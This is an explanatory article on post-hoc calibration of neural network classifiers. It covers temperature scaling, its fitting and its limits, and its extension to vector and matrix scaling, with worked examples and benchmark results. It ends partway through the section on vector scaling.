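# Temperature scaling and its variants for calibrating neural network classifiers

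## What calibration is, and how a correction is fitted and scored after training

A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about nine in ten of the images it labels "cat" with probability 0.9 should show cats. Trained neural networks are often miscalibrated. The usual remedy is a small correction fitted after training. The best-known correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number. Other methods replace that number with one per class, a full matrix, a mixture of predictions or a value computed for each image. Whether the extra parameters are worth having depends a good deal on the kind of calibration required and how it is measured.

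### Logits, confidence and three definitions of calibration

A network that sorts images into K classes ends in K real numbers, one raw score per class. These are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the largest logit is the predicted class, and its probability, here 0.67, is the confidence. Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one regardless of how the model was trained, so the formula does not guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.67 are correct 67% of the time.

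A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The idea is much older than neural networks. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces it to meteorology and reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. The forecaster put the chance of rain between 40 and 49% on 15 occasions, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly low. Calibration is a property of a long run of predictions, so it cannot be judged from a single forecast.

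With more than two classes, calibration can be defined more or less strictly. Top-label calibration requires only that among images whose predicted class has confidence p, the network is right on a fraction p. Per-class calibration requires that for each class k, among images to which the network gives class k a probability of p, a fraction p belong to k, whether or not k was the top choice. Full calibration requires that among images with the same output vector, the frequency of each class equals its probability in that vector. It implies both weaker properties.

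A classifier can be calibrated under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose a network outputs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for a group of images of which 60% belong to class 1, 40% to class 2 and none to class 3. The top label is calibrated, but the probabilities for classes 2 and 3 are wrong. Silva Filho and colleagues built a less obvious example with 40 images, where per-class calibration holds and top-label calibration fails. Class 1 gets probability 0.4 on 20 images, and 8 of them belong to it. But class 1 is the predicted class on only ten of the 20, and 3 of those ten predictions are right. Together with ten predictions of other classes at confidence 0.4, they have an accuracy of 35% rather than 40%. This matters for the variants of temperature scaling because a separate multiplier for each class can correct errors in the lower-ranked probabilities that don't affect a top-label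 measure.

### Fitting a map on held-out images

Post-hoc calibration leaves the trained network frozen and adds a function from outputs to outputs. One runs the network on a calibration set, that is, labelled images kept out of training, and stores its logits alongside the true labels. An optimiser then chooses the parameters of the function that minimise the log loss on these stored pairs, and from then on the function transforms every prediction the network makes. Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, over n images with true classes y₁ to yₙ:

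$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,\,y_i}$$

Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, suits the purpose because its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

The correction must be fitted to images that were not used to train the network. As Guo and colleagues explain, once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. A correction fitted to those same images would raise confidence further, which is usually the wrong direction. The method also assumes that later images come from the same distribution as the calibration set. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) fitted a temperature on clean photographs and applied it to heavily corrupted ones, and the calibration of one network, EVA, was worse than with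 no correction.

The ancestor of these methods is Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for support vector machines. Those classifiers output signed distances from a decision boundary, which have no natural reading as probabilities and first need converting to that scale, hence "scaling". For a two-class network with a single logit z, Platt scaling computes

$$q = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

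and fits the two numbers a and b by log loss. The multiplier a stretches or shrinks the logits. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a logit of 3 goes from a probability of 0.95 to 0.82. The offset b moves the point at which the probability crosses one half, so it can change which class wins. Temperature scaling keeps only the multiplier, writes it as 1/T, and applies it to all K logits.

### Three scores

Log loss serves for testing as well as for fitting. Its main companion is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label written as zeros and a one:

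$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{i,k} - y_{i,k})^2$$

Here the label entry is 1 for the true class of image i and 0 for every other class. For the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the log loss is 0.36 and the Brier score is 0.14 if the true class is class 1. If the true class is class 3, the log loss is 2.30 and the Brier score is 1.34. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, but log loss grows without limit as the predicted probability of the true class approaches zero, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average log loss. Both scores have their lowest expected value only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

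Neither score measures calibration by itself. For that, most papers report the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc their accuracy and conf their average confidence. Suppose 200 test predictions fall into three bins:

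| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.50–0.75 | 60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.75–1.00 | 120 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.095, or 9.5%. The classifier is overconfident in the two upper bins, where confidence exceeds accuracy, and underconfident in the lowest bin. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a single model can be both, at different levels of confidence. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap so that overconfidence and underconfidence don't cancel in the sum.

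This form of ECE tests only top-label calibration, and its value depends on the binning. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers of images. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) used 100 such equal-count bins in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Sampling noise in bins with few examples also raises ECE, so values from different papers are seldom strictly comparable.

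### What a correction can and cannot remove

Log loss and the Brier score each split exactly into two parts, calibration error and refinement error. To compute them, one groups the test images by output vector and finds the true class frequencies within each group. Calibration error is the average discrepancy between the network's vectors and those frequencies, measured by squared distance for the Brier score and by Kullback–Leibler divergence for log loss. Refinement error is the loss that would remain if the network predicted those frequencies, because images of different classes share a group.

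Silva Filho and colleagues show how a loss splits into calibration error and refinement error, using ten examples and three classes. Four examples receive the output (0.9, 0.1, 0.0); three of them belong to class 1 and one to class 2. The other six receive (0.6, 0.2, 0.2); one belongs to class 1, three to class 2 and two to class 3. The Brier score is 0.71, of which 0.19 is calibration error and 0.52 is refinement error. The log loss is 1.12, of which 0.29 is calibration error and 0.83 is refinement error.

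A correction's only input is the output vector, so it must map all six examples in the second group to the same new vector. The best choice is their class frequencies, (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), which removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement error unchanged. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) proved that, in general, refinement error is the lowest expected loss that any function of the outputs can reach, and calibration error is the rest of the network's expected loss. A function that keeps distinct vectors distinct leaves refinement error unchanged, while merging vectors can raise it. Lowering it requires a better network. In the ten-example case, the six tied examples did not all have the same input features, and a model that used those features fully would reach a Brier score of 0.45.

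Temperature scaling can't remove all the calibration error in this example. The ideal correction changes the second group's prediction from class 1 to class 2, which raises the number of correct answers from four to six out of ten. Temperature scaling can't make that change because it divides all the logits by the same positive number, which keeps them in the same order. It is therefore accuracy-preserving, meaning that it never changes the predicted class.

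With real images, almost no two output vectors are identical, so group frequencies can't be measured directly. Instead, one can fit a correction and measure how much it reduces the loss on test images. Berta and colleagues use the loss after temperature scaling as an estimate of refinement error. This estimate is too high to the extent that a single temperature leaves some miscalibration uncorrected.

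The split also explains why a low ECE proves little. With ten equally common classes, a correction could discard the network's output and return 0.1 for every class. Whichever class the tie-break picks would be right one time in ten, at a confidence of 0.1, so the ECE would be zero. This prediction even satisfies full calibration, but it is useless, with a log loss of 2.30 and a Brier score of 0.9. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, uses the constant prediction of class frequencies to argue that corrections should be ranked by how much they lower the Brier score, with ECE kept as a diagnostic. Since no correction can reduce refinement error, any fall in the expected Brier score has to come from calibration error, and any refinement error a correction adds raises the same score. The choice of metric changes the rankings in the benchmark,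 where corrections that replace probabilities with bin averages do well on ECE and poorly on the Brier score.

### The image datasets

Most of the evidence on temperature scaling and its variants comes from three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, officially divided, as *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) describes, into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. Guo and colleagues held back 5,000 CIFAR training images for calibration, and for ImageNet they used 25,000 images for calibration and another 25,000 for testing:

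| Dataset | Classes (K) | Calibration images | Test images | Calibration images per class (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25 |

Split sizes are fairly standard for CIFAR but vary for ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues fitted on 20% of the validation set and tested on the other 80%, while Hekler and colleagues fitted on 10%, or about five images per class. That is plenty for fitting one temperature but very little for a method that fits several parameters per class.

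### Are deep networks overconfident?

Interest in calibrating neural networks dates largely from 2017, when Guo and colleagues reported that the networks were no longer well calibrated. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found them well calibrated on two-class problems. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a small network of an older design, had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. On ImageNet, two large networks had ECEs of 5.48% and 6.28%.

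They looked for causes by varying one factor at a time. ECE rose with depth, width and batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations inside the network), and fell with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim causation. Their most telling observation comes from a single training run on CIFAR-100, where the network's probabilities were already overfitting, as measured by log loss, while its test error still fell from 29% to 27%. Overfitting may not be the only cause, though. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression is overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data.

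Four years later, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families and found that several recent ones were both accurate and well calibrated, notably the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which don't use the convolutional filters of older image networks. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the improvement. For one ResNet-based model, ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 1.82% and 1.85% whether pretraining used 1.3 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspected the architecture, but *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) points out that optimisers and benchmark datasets have also changed over the years.

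Hekler and colleagues found that the newer networks ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were systematically underconfident on ImageNet, rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly with an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for a Vision Transformer. Scaling by a single temperature removed much of ConvNeXt's calibration error, lowering its ECE to 1.6%, while the Vision Transformer's fell only to 2.1%. The experiments could not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data and training recipe. The pattern also did not hold on four medical imaging datasets, where the convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the others.

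Even a newer backbone that starts out well calibrated can lose that property during fine-tuning, when training again passes over a small dataset many times, according to recent work cited by Berta and colleagues. Models can also be underconfident. In the brain-tumour study *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a Vision Transformer and a ResNet-50 were both mildly underconfident on MRI scans, although the alarming figures in 2017 came from ResNets. The fitted temperature averaged 0.62, which raises confidence, and it cut the ECE from about 7% to about 2% for both models.

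## Temperature scaling: one number for every class and image

Temperature scaling divides an image's logits by one positive number, the temperature T, and then applies the softmax as usual:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The same T applies to every class and every image, and T = 1 gives back the network's own probabilities. For an image with logits (4, 2, 1), a temperature of 2 halves the logits to (2, 1, 0.5), and the confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63:

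| T | Scaled logits | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (8, 4, 2) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 1 | (4, 2, 1) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| 5 | (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.07 |

The last column gives the entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K (here 1.10), when all classes are equally probable. The predicted class's probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero, and every class's probability approaches 1/K as T grows without limit.

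### What the temperature changes

The log-odds between two classes, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, equals the difference between their logits. Dividing the logits by T therefore divides every log-odds by T:

$$\log\frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{T}$$

In the example, class 1 starts out 7.4 times as probable as class 2 and 20 times as probable as class 3. At T = 2 the ratios are 2.7 and 4.5, the square roots of the original ratios. In general, temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to one. The square roots of the original probabilities are 0.92, 0.34 and 0.20. Dividing them by their sum, 1.46, gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 again.

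This second form is useful when a classifier supplies only probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that scaling the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same answer as scaling the logits. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the original logits can't be recovered from them, but the correction doesn't depend on that constant. The one practical problem is a probability that the computer has rounded to zero. Its logarithm is infinite, so software has to clip the probability first.

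Temperature scaling preserves accuracy because it doesn't change the order of the logits. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other map linear in the logits preserves accuracy for every possible input.

Raising T always raises the entropy of an image's prediction, unless all classes were already equally probable. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence is the original rescaled by some temperature, provided the original has a single most probable class and no zero probabilities. For example, Mattei and Loureiro start from (0.01, 0.09, 0.9) and look for the closest distribution with an entropy of 0.9. It is about (0.12, 0.26, 0.62), which corresponds to T ≈ 2.7. With other measures of closeness, temperature scaling generally doesn't give the closest distribution.

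Raising the temperature makes each prediction less certain, but it can make the average prediction more lopsided. Take two images in a two-class problem, with probabilities (0.01, 0.99) and (0.9, 0.1). The average probability of class 1 is 0.455. At T = 2 the predictions soften to (0.09, 0.91) and (0.75, 0.25), and the average drops to 0.42, further from an even split. Anyone who uses the probabilities to estimate how common each class is should therefore check the average after scaling.

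### Fitting T by log loss

The algebra is simplest in terms of the inverse temperature, β = 1/T. For image i with true class yᵢ, the log loss is

$$L_i(\beta) = \log\sum_{k} e^{\beta z_{i,k}} - \beta z_{i,y_i}$$

Its slope with respect to β is

$$\frac{dL_i}{d\beta} = \sum_k p_{i,k}\, z_{i,k} - z_{i,y_i}$$

The first term is the average of the image's logits, weighted by the scaled probabilities, and the second is the logit of the true class. Differentiating again gives the variance of the logits under the same probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in β, and an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The loss is not convex in T, since it flattens out towards log K at high temperatures, but its minimum is the same.

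At the temperature that minimizes the average loss on the calibration set, the slope of that loss is zero. The average logit of the true class then equals the average logit expected under the scaled probabilities. Guo and colleagues start with this equality as a constraint and derive temperature scaling as the solution with the greatest entropy that satisfies it.

The same condition has a more readable form. The entropy of the prediction for image i is

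$$H_i(\beta) = \log\sum_{k} e^{\beta z_{i,k}} - \beta \sum_k p_{i,k}\, z_{i,k}$$

Subtracting this from the log loss cancels the first term and leaves

$$L_i - H_i = \beta\Bigl(\sum_k p_{i,k}\, z_{i,k} - z_{i,y_i}\Bigr)$$

The term in brackets is the slope of the log loss, and its average is zero at the minimum. The average log loss therefore equals the average entropy at the fitted temperature.

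Entropy is the log loss one would expect if the predicted probabilities were correct. The fit therefore picks the temperature at which the network's average log loss equals the value its own probabilities imply. Before fitting, one can compare the log loss with the entropy at T = 1. If the log loss is larger, the network is overconfident in this sense and the fitted T will be above 1. If it is smaller, the fitted T will be below 1.

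Suppose a calibration set consists of 100 images that all have logits (4, 2, 1), and that 66 belong to class 1, 14 to class 2 and 20 to class 3. At T = 1 the log loss is 1.05, twice the entropy of 0.52, which is the log loss we would expect if the network's probabilities were correct. The average true-class logit is 0.66 × 4 + 0.14 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 3.12, while its expected value under the network's probabilities is 3.65. Raising T lowers the expected value until it matches the actual average at T = 1.99, where log loss and entropy are both 0.90. The probabilities are then (0.63, 0.23, 0.14), which are still wrong for every class, because adjusting the single parameter T can match the average logit but not each class's frequency.

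The variance that makes the loss convex also indicates how many images are needed to fit T. If the scaled probabilities are correct, the standard error of 1/T is roughly 1/√(nV), where n is the number of images and V is the average variance of the logits. In the example, V is 1.41, so with 100 images, one standard error either side of 1/T = 0.5 covers temperatures from about 1.7 to 2.4. With the 5,000 calibration images usual for CIFAR, the range is about 1.95 to 2.05.

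Because temperature scaling fits only one number, it overfits little. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues used the log loss after temperature scaling to decide when to stop training. They measured that loss on the same images they used to fit T, and the stopping point was as good as with five-fold cross-validation, which uses separate images for fitting and measurement. Even with one parameter, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%.

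### A calibration set without errors

Fitting T fails when the network classifies every calibration image correctly. Each true class then has the largest logit, so lowering T always raises its probability, and the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero. In that limit, every prediction would get probability 1, and any misclassified new image would have infinite log loss.

This can happen even with an imperfect network, and is most likely when the network is very accurate and the calibration set is small. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting every image right in a calibration set of 100, but less than a 1% chance in a set of 500.

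Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that the correction can never make the network more confident than it was. The price is that an underconfident network stays underconfident. Berta and colleagues instead mix the scaled prediction with a small amount of the uniform distribution:

$$q_k = \frac{n}{n+1}\,p_k(T) + \frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

where n is the number of calibration images. This is a form of Laplace smoothing, and it amounts to adding one imaginary image about which the correction knows nothing. With n = 100 and K = 10, the highest possible confidence is 0.991. A class with no probability before smoothing receives about 0.001, so a confident mistake costs a log loss of 6.9. The mixing has almost no effect when n is large, and it never alters the predicted class.

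### Solvers, and a fault in the original code

Minimising a convex function of one variable is among the easiest optimisation problems. Guo and colleagues needed ten iterations of a conjugate gradient method, which took a fraction of a second, and reported that even a naive search over values of T was faster than fitting any of the other corrections they tried. Berta and colleagues use bisection to search over log β between −16 and 16. At each of 30 steps, they check the sign of the slope at the midpoint and discard the half that can't contain the minimum, which narrows the interval to a width of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Scikit-learn now also includes temperature scaling, using a standard one-dimensional minimiser.

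Even so, the code that accompanied the 2017 paper often failed to reach the minimum. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, found this while comparing implementations on stored predictions for tabular data, that is, datasets in rows and columns. Their multi-class benchmark has 1,365 experiments, from 65 datasets, seven kinds of model and three train–test splits, and there is a separate benchmark of 2,184 two-class experiments. The table gives the average change in test loss relative to no correction, so negative numbers are improvements:

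| Implementation | Log loss, multi-class | Brier score, multi-class | Log loss, two-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original public code | +0.0278 | +0.0112 | +0.0043 |
| torchcal | −0.0116 | −0.0024 | not tested |
| probmetrics (bisection and smoothing) | −0.0148 | −0.0024 | −0.0167 |

The formula and the data were the same in each case. The temperature that minimizes log loss on the calibration set can't have a higher loss there than T = 1, because T = 1 is one of the candidates. An average rise of 0.0278 in log loss on test data therefore suggested that the solver was at fault. Berta and colleagues reported the problem to the code's developers, who fixed it, and the current version performs better than these figures suggest.

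Comparisons that used the older code as a baseline may have made temperature scaling look weaker than it is, and readers can seldom tell which version an experiment used. With the sound solver, temperature scaling does give an average gain, but the gain is uneven across datasets. When Berta and colleagues ranked the methods on each of the 65 multi-class datasets, temperature scaling did not rank significantly differently from no correction.

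### Other ways to choose T

Log loss is the usual criterion for choosing the temperature, but there are others. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) choose the temperature at which average confidence on the calibration set equals accuracy. They call this rule expectation consistency. Average confidence falls steadily from 1 towards 1/K as T rises, so exactly one temperature meets the condition if accuracy lies between those values. If accuracy is 100%, this rule also drives T to zero.

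In the example of 100 images, accuracy is 66%, and confidence matches it at T = 1.79 instead of 1.99. The top label is now calibrated, and the log loss is barely higher, at 0.907 against 0.904. The two criteria disagree because log loss also takes account of how probability is divided among the lower-ranked classes, where class 3 turned up more often than its logit suggested. According to Mattei and Loureiro, expectation consistency does about as well as log loss in practice, and Clarté and colleagues proved that it can do better on some synthetic problems. (Bruno Loureiro is an author of both papers.)

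T can be chosen more directly by minimising calibration error itself. Ordinary ECE is hard to minimise with gradient-based optimisers because each image belongs entirely to one bin until its confidence crosses a boundary. The resulting jumps in ECE provide no useful gradient. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) replaces the bins with overlapping ones. Each image belongs partly to every bin, with a weight that falls off with the squared distance between its confidence and the bin's centre, so the error varies smoothly with T.

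On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the temperature chosen this way gave a lower ECE than the one chosen by log loss. The advantage was larger on artificially corrupted test images, which were not used to fit either temperature. But some advantage in ECE is unsurprising, because Karandikar and colleagues minimised a closely related quantity. That quantity also measures calibration only for the top label.

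When confidence values are used to decide which predictions to trust, their order matters more than their exact values. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) studies selective classification, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. It chooses T from a grid of values to minimize the area under the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among answered images against the share of images answered. The chosen T may not produce calibrated confidence values.

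It is even possible to fit T without seeing any probabilities. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, consider a two-class model that will reveal only whether its probability s for the positive class is above a chosen threshold t. They allow one such question per labelled example. For a positive example, draw t at random between 0 and 1 and record a loss of 1/t if s is below t and zero otherwise. The average of this loss over all thresholds is

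$$\int_s^1 \frac{1}{t}\,dt = -\log s$$

which is exactly the log loss. A mirror-image rule handles negative examples, and a change of variable extends the argument to predictions at any temperature.

The answers are noisier than probabilities would be, especially when the model makes confident mistakes. As β approaches zero, the true log loss approaches log 2, or about 0.69, but the loss estimated from any finite sample approaches zero. Minimising the estimate would therefore give a useless result, so the fit needs a modified objective. Plaud and colleagues intend the method for language models that answer yes-or-no questions through an interface that hides their probabilities. Some of these interfaces let the user add a constant to the logit of one answer, which turns the model's choice between the two answers into the required comparison.

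### From Cox to neural networks

Guo and colleagues, who introduced the method under its present name, knew of no earlier use of a temperature for calibrating probabilities. They cited its use in statistical mechanics and in knowledge distillation, where a small network learns to imitate the softened probabilities of a larger one. The name comes from physics, where a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to e^(−E/T), in suitable units. This is the softmax formula with the logits as negative energies. As T rises, the probability spreads from the lowest-energy state to the others.

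Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 proposed a test of whether a set of yes-or-no forecasts was calibrated. Cox multiplied the log-odds of every forecast by one number β, estimated it from the outcomes, and tested whether it differed from 1. If β is above 1, Cox wrote, the probabilities "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough"; if it is between 0 and 1, they vary too much. In today's terms, the first set of forecasts is underconfident and needs a temperature below 1, and the second is overconfident. Guo and colleagues fitted the same number to correct forecasts rather than to test them.

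Medical researchers still use versions of the test, usually with an intercept as well as the slope β. The test is known to miss some kinds of miscalibration. *COX calibration analysis*, part of the documentation for the Python calibration package calzone, describes a model that is overconfident at low and high probabilities and underconfident in between. Its slope can be exactly 1 and its intercept 0, the same values a perfectly calibrated model would have. Temperature scaling has the same weakness, because a fitted temperature of 1 means only that no single multiplier would lower the log loss.

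### The order of images can change

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within each image, but with three or more classes it can change the order of images by confidence. The prediction with the highest confidence before scaling may not have the highest confidence after it. With two classes, the order of images stays the same, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by T keeps the gaps in order.

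With three or more classes it can fail. Take one image with probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and another with (0.58, 0.21, 0.21). The first has the higher confidence. At T = 0.5 one squares the probabilities and rescales, and the confidences become 0.36/0.52 = 0.69 and 0.336/0.425 = 0.79, so the second image is now ahead. The formula for confidence shows where the difference arises. If m is the predicted class,

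$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne m} (p_j/p_m)^{1/T}}$$

Lowering T shrinks all the ratios in the sum, but it shrinks small ratios by a larger factor than large ones. As T approaches zero, only the most probable competing class matters. For the first image, that class has two-thirds of the top class's probability, whereas the second image has two competing classes with little more than a third each. At very high temperatures, confidence depends on the gap between the largest logit and the average of all the logits, so a single strong competing class lowers it less.

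*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes in which the order changes in both directions:

| Image | Probabilities at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.3 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

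Image B moves from second place to first when T falls to 0.3, and to last when T rises to 3. This matters for any system that acts on the most confident predictions and sends the rest to a person. Reordering can also change ranking-based scores such as the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the probabilities rank examples of a class above the others. Berta and colleagues note that temperature scaling can change this area on multi-class problems, even though accuracy is fixed.

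It is less clear how often this change in ranking matters. Two images swap places if their sums in the formula above are equal exactly once between T = 1 and the fitted temperature. The number of affected pairs therefore depends on how far T moves and how the lower-ranked probabilities vary from image to image. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) works through a similar example and argues that the effect on selective classification is limited to a vanishingly small subset of inputs, those whose sums are equal at the fitted temperature. This leaves out pairs that tied before T reached that value and have already swapped. Choosing T by the risk–coverage curve makes sense only if the order changes often enough to justify tuning it.

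### What one number cannot correct

Suppose a network tells cats from dogs, always with a confidence of 0.8. It is right 70% of the time when it predicts "cat" and 90% of the time when it predicts "dog". If the two predictions are equally common, overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the confidence, so the ECE is zero. Log loss and expectation consistency both choose T = 1, leaving the network overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs. Changing the temperature to help one group would hurt the other. Assigning a confidence of 0.7 to cat predictions and 0.9 to dog predictions would lower the log loss from 0.50 to 0.47.

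The same conflict can arise between images of a single class if the network is overconfident about some and underconfident about others. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence in all of them. Temperature scaling also can't change the order of the class probabilities. Among the 100 images with logits (4, 2, 1), class 3 was more common than class 2, but temperature scaling will give it a lower probability at any temperature.

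Platt scaling, which adds an offset to the scaled log-odds, can correct both groups in the cat and dog example. Multiplying the log-odds of "cat" by 1.10 and subtracting 0.67 turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.7 and 0.2 into 0.1.

Berta and colleagues show how special the conditions are under which a multiplier alone suffices. They take a two-class problem in which the logit z follows a bell-shaped normal distribution within each class. Bayes' rule then gives the exact correction:

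$$P(\text{class 1} \mid z) = \sigma(az^2 + bz + c)$$

The squared term disappears only if the logits have the same variance in both classes, and the constant c only if the means, variances and class frequencies happen to balance. For instance, if the two classes are equally common and their logits have means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 8 in each class, the exact correction is a temperature of 2. If the first class is instead three times as common as the second, the correction also needs an offset of log 3, or about 1.10.

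In their two-class benchmark, the multiplier alone lowered average log loss by 0.0142, the multiplier with an offset by 0.0154, and the version that also included the squared term by 0.0181. Only the version with the squared term was significantly better than all the others. Adding the offset lowered log loss by a further 0.0012, about half of the 0.0025 improvement from adding Laplace smoothing to plain temperature scaling on the same data.

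## Vector and matrix scaling: separate multipliers and offsets for the classes

Platt scaling corrects the cat and dog example because its offset makes one class more probable and the other less. Vector scaling and matrix scaling extend Platt scaling to K classes. Guo and colleagues introduced both in 2017, alongside temperature scaling.

Vector scaling gives each class k its own multiplier aₖ and its own offset bₖ:

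$$q_k = \frac{e^{a_k z_k + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{a_j z_j + b_j}}$$

If every multiplier equals 1/T and every offset is zero, this is temperature scaling, as *probly* (2026), which describes many methods for handling uncertainty in machine learning, points out. Matrix scaling goes further and makes each new score a weighted sum of all K logits, plus an offset:

$$q = \text{softmax}(Wz + b), \qquad (Wz + b)_k = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_{kj}\, z_j + b_k$$

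Here W is a K × K matrix. When all its entries off the diagonal are zero, matrix scaling reduces to vector scaling. The number of parameters grows quickly with the number of classes:

| | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | K(K+1) | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |
| Calibration images in 2017 | | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |

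A few of these parameters are redundant. Adding the same number to all the offsets, or to every entry in a column of W, shifts every score by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. Matrix scaling therefore has K² − 1 parameters that affect the output. On CIFAR-100 that is 9,999, still about twice the number of calibration images.

The log loss is convex in all these parameters, as it is in 1/T, but fitting them takes longer than for temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, finding a near-optimal vector scaling solution took Guo and colleagues at least 100 times as long as finding the temperature. The fitting time grows in proportion to K for vector scaling and to K² for matrix scaling.

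### What each parameter does

An offset makes a class more or less likely on every image. Raising bₖ by 0.69, the logarithm of 2, doubles the odds of class k against every other class. In the earlier example of 100 images with logits (4, 2, 1), class 3 was more common than class 2 but had a lower logit, and no temperature could reverse the order of their predicted probabilities. Offsets of 0, 0.45 and 1.81 turn the logits into (4, 2.45, 2.81), which give probabilities that match the observed frequencies of 0.66, 0.14 and 0.20. The log loss is then 0.87, compared with 0.90 at the best temperature.

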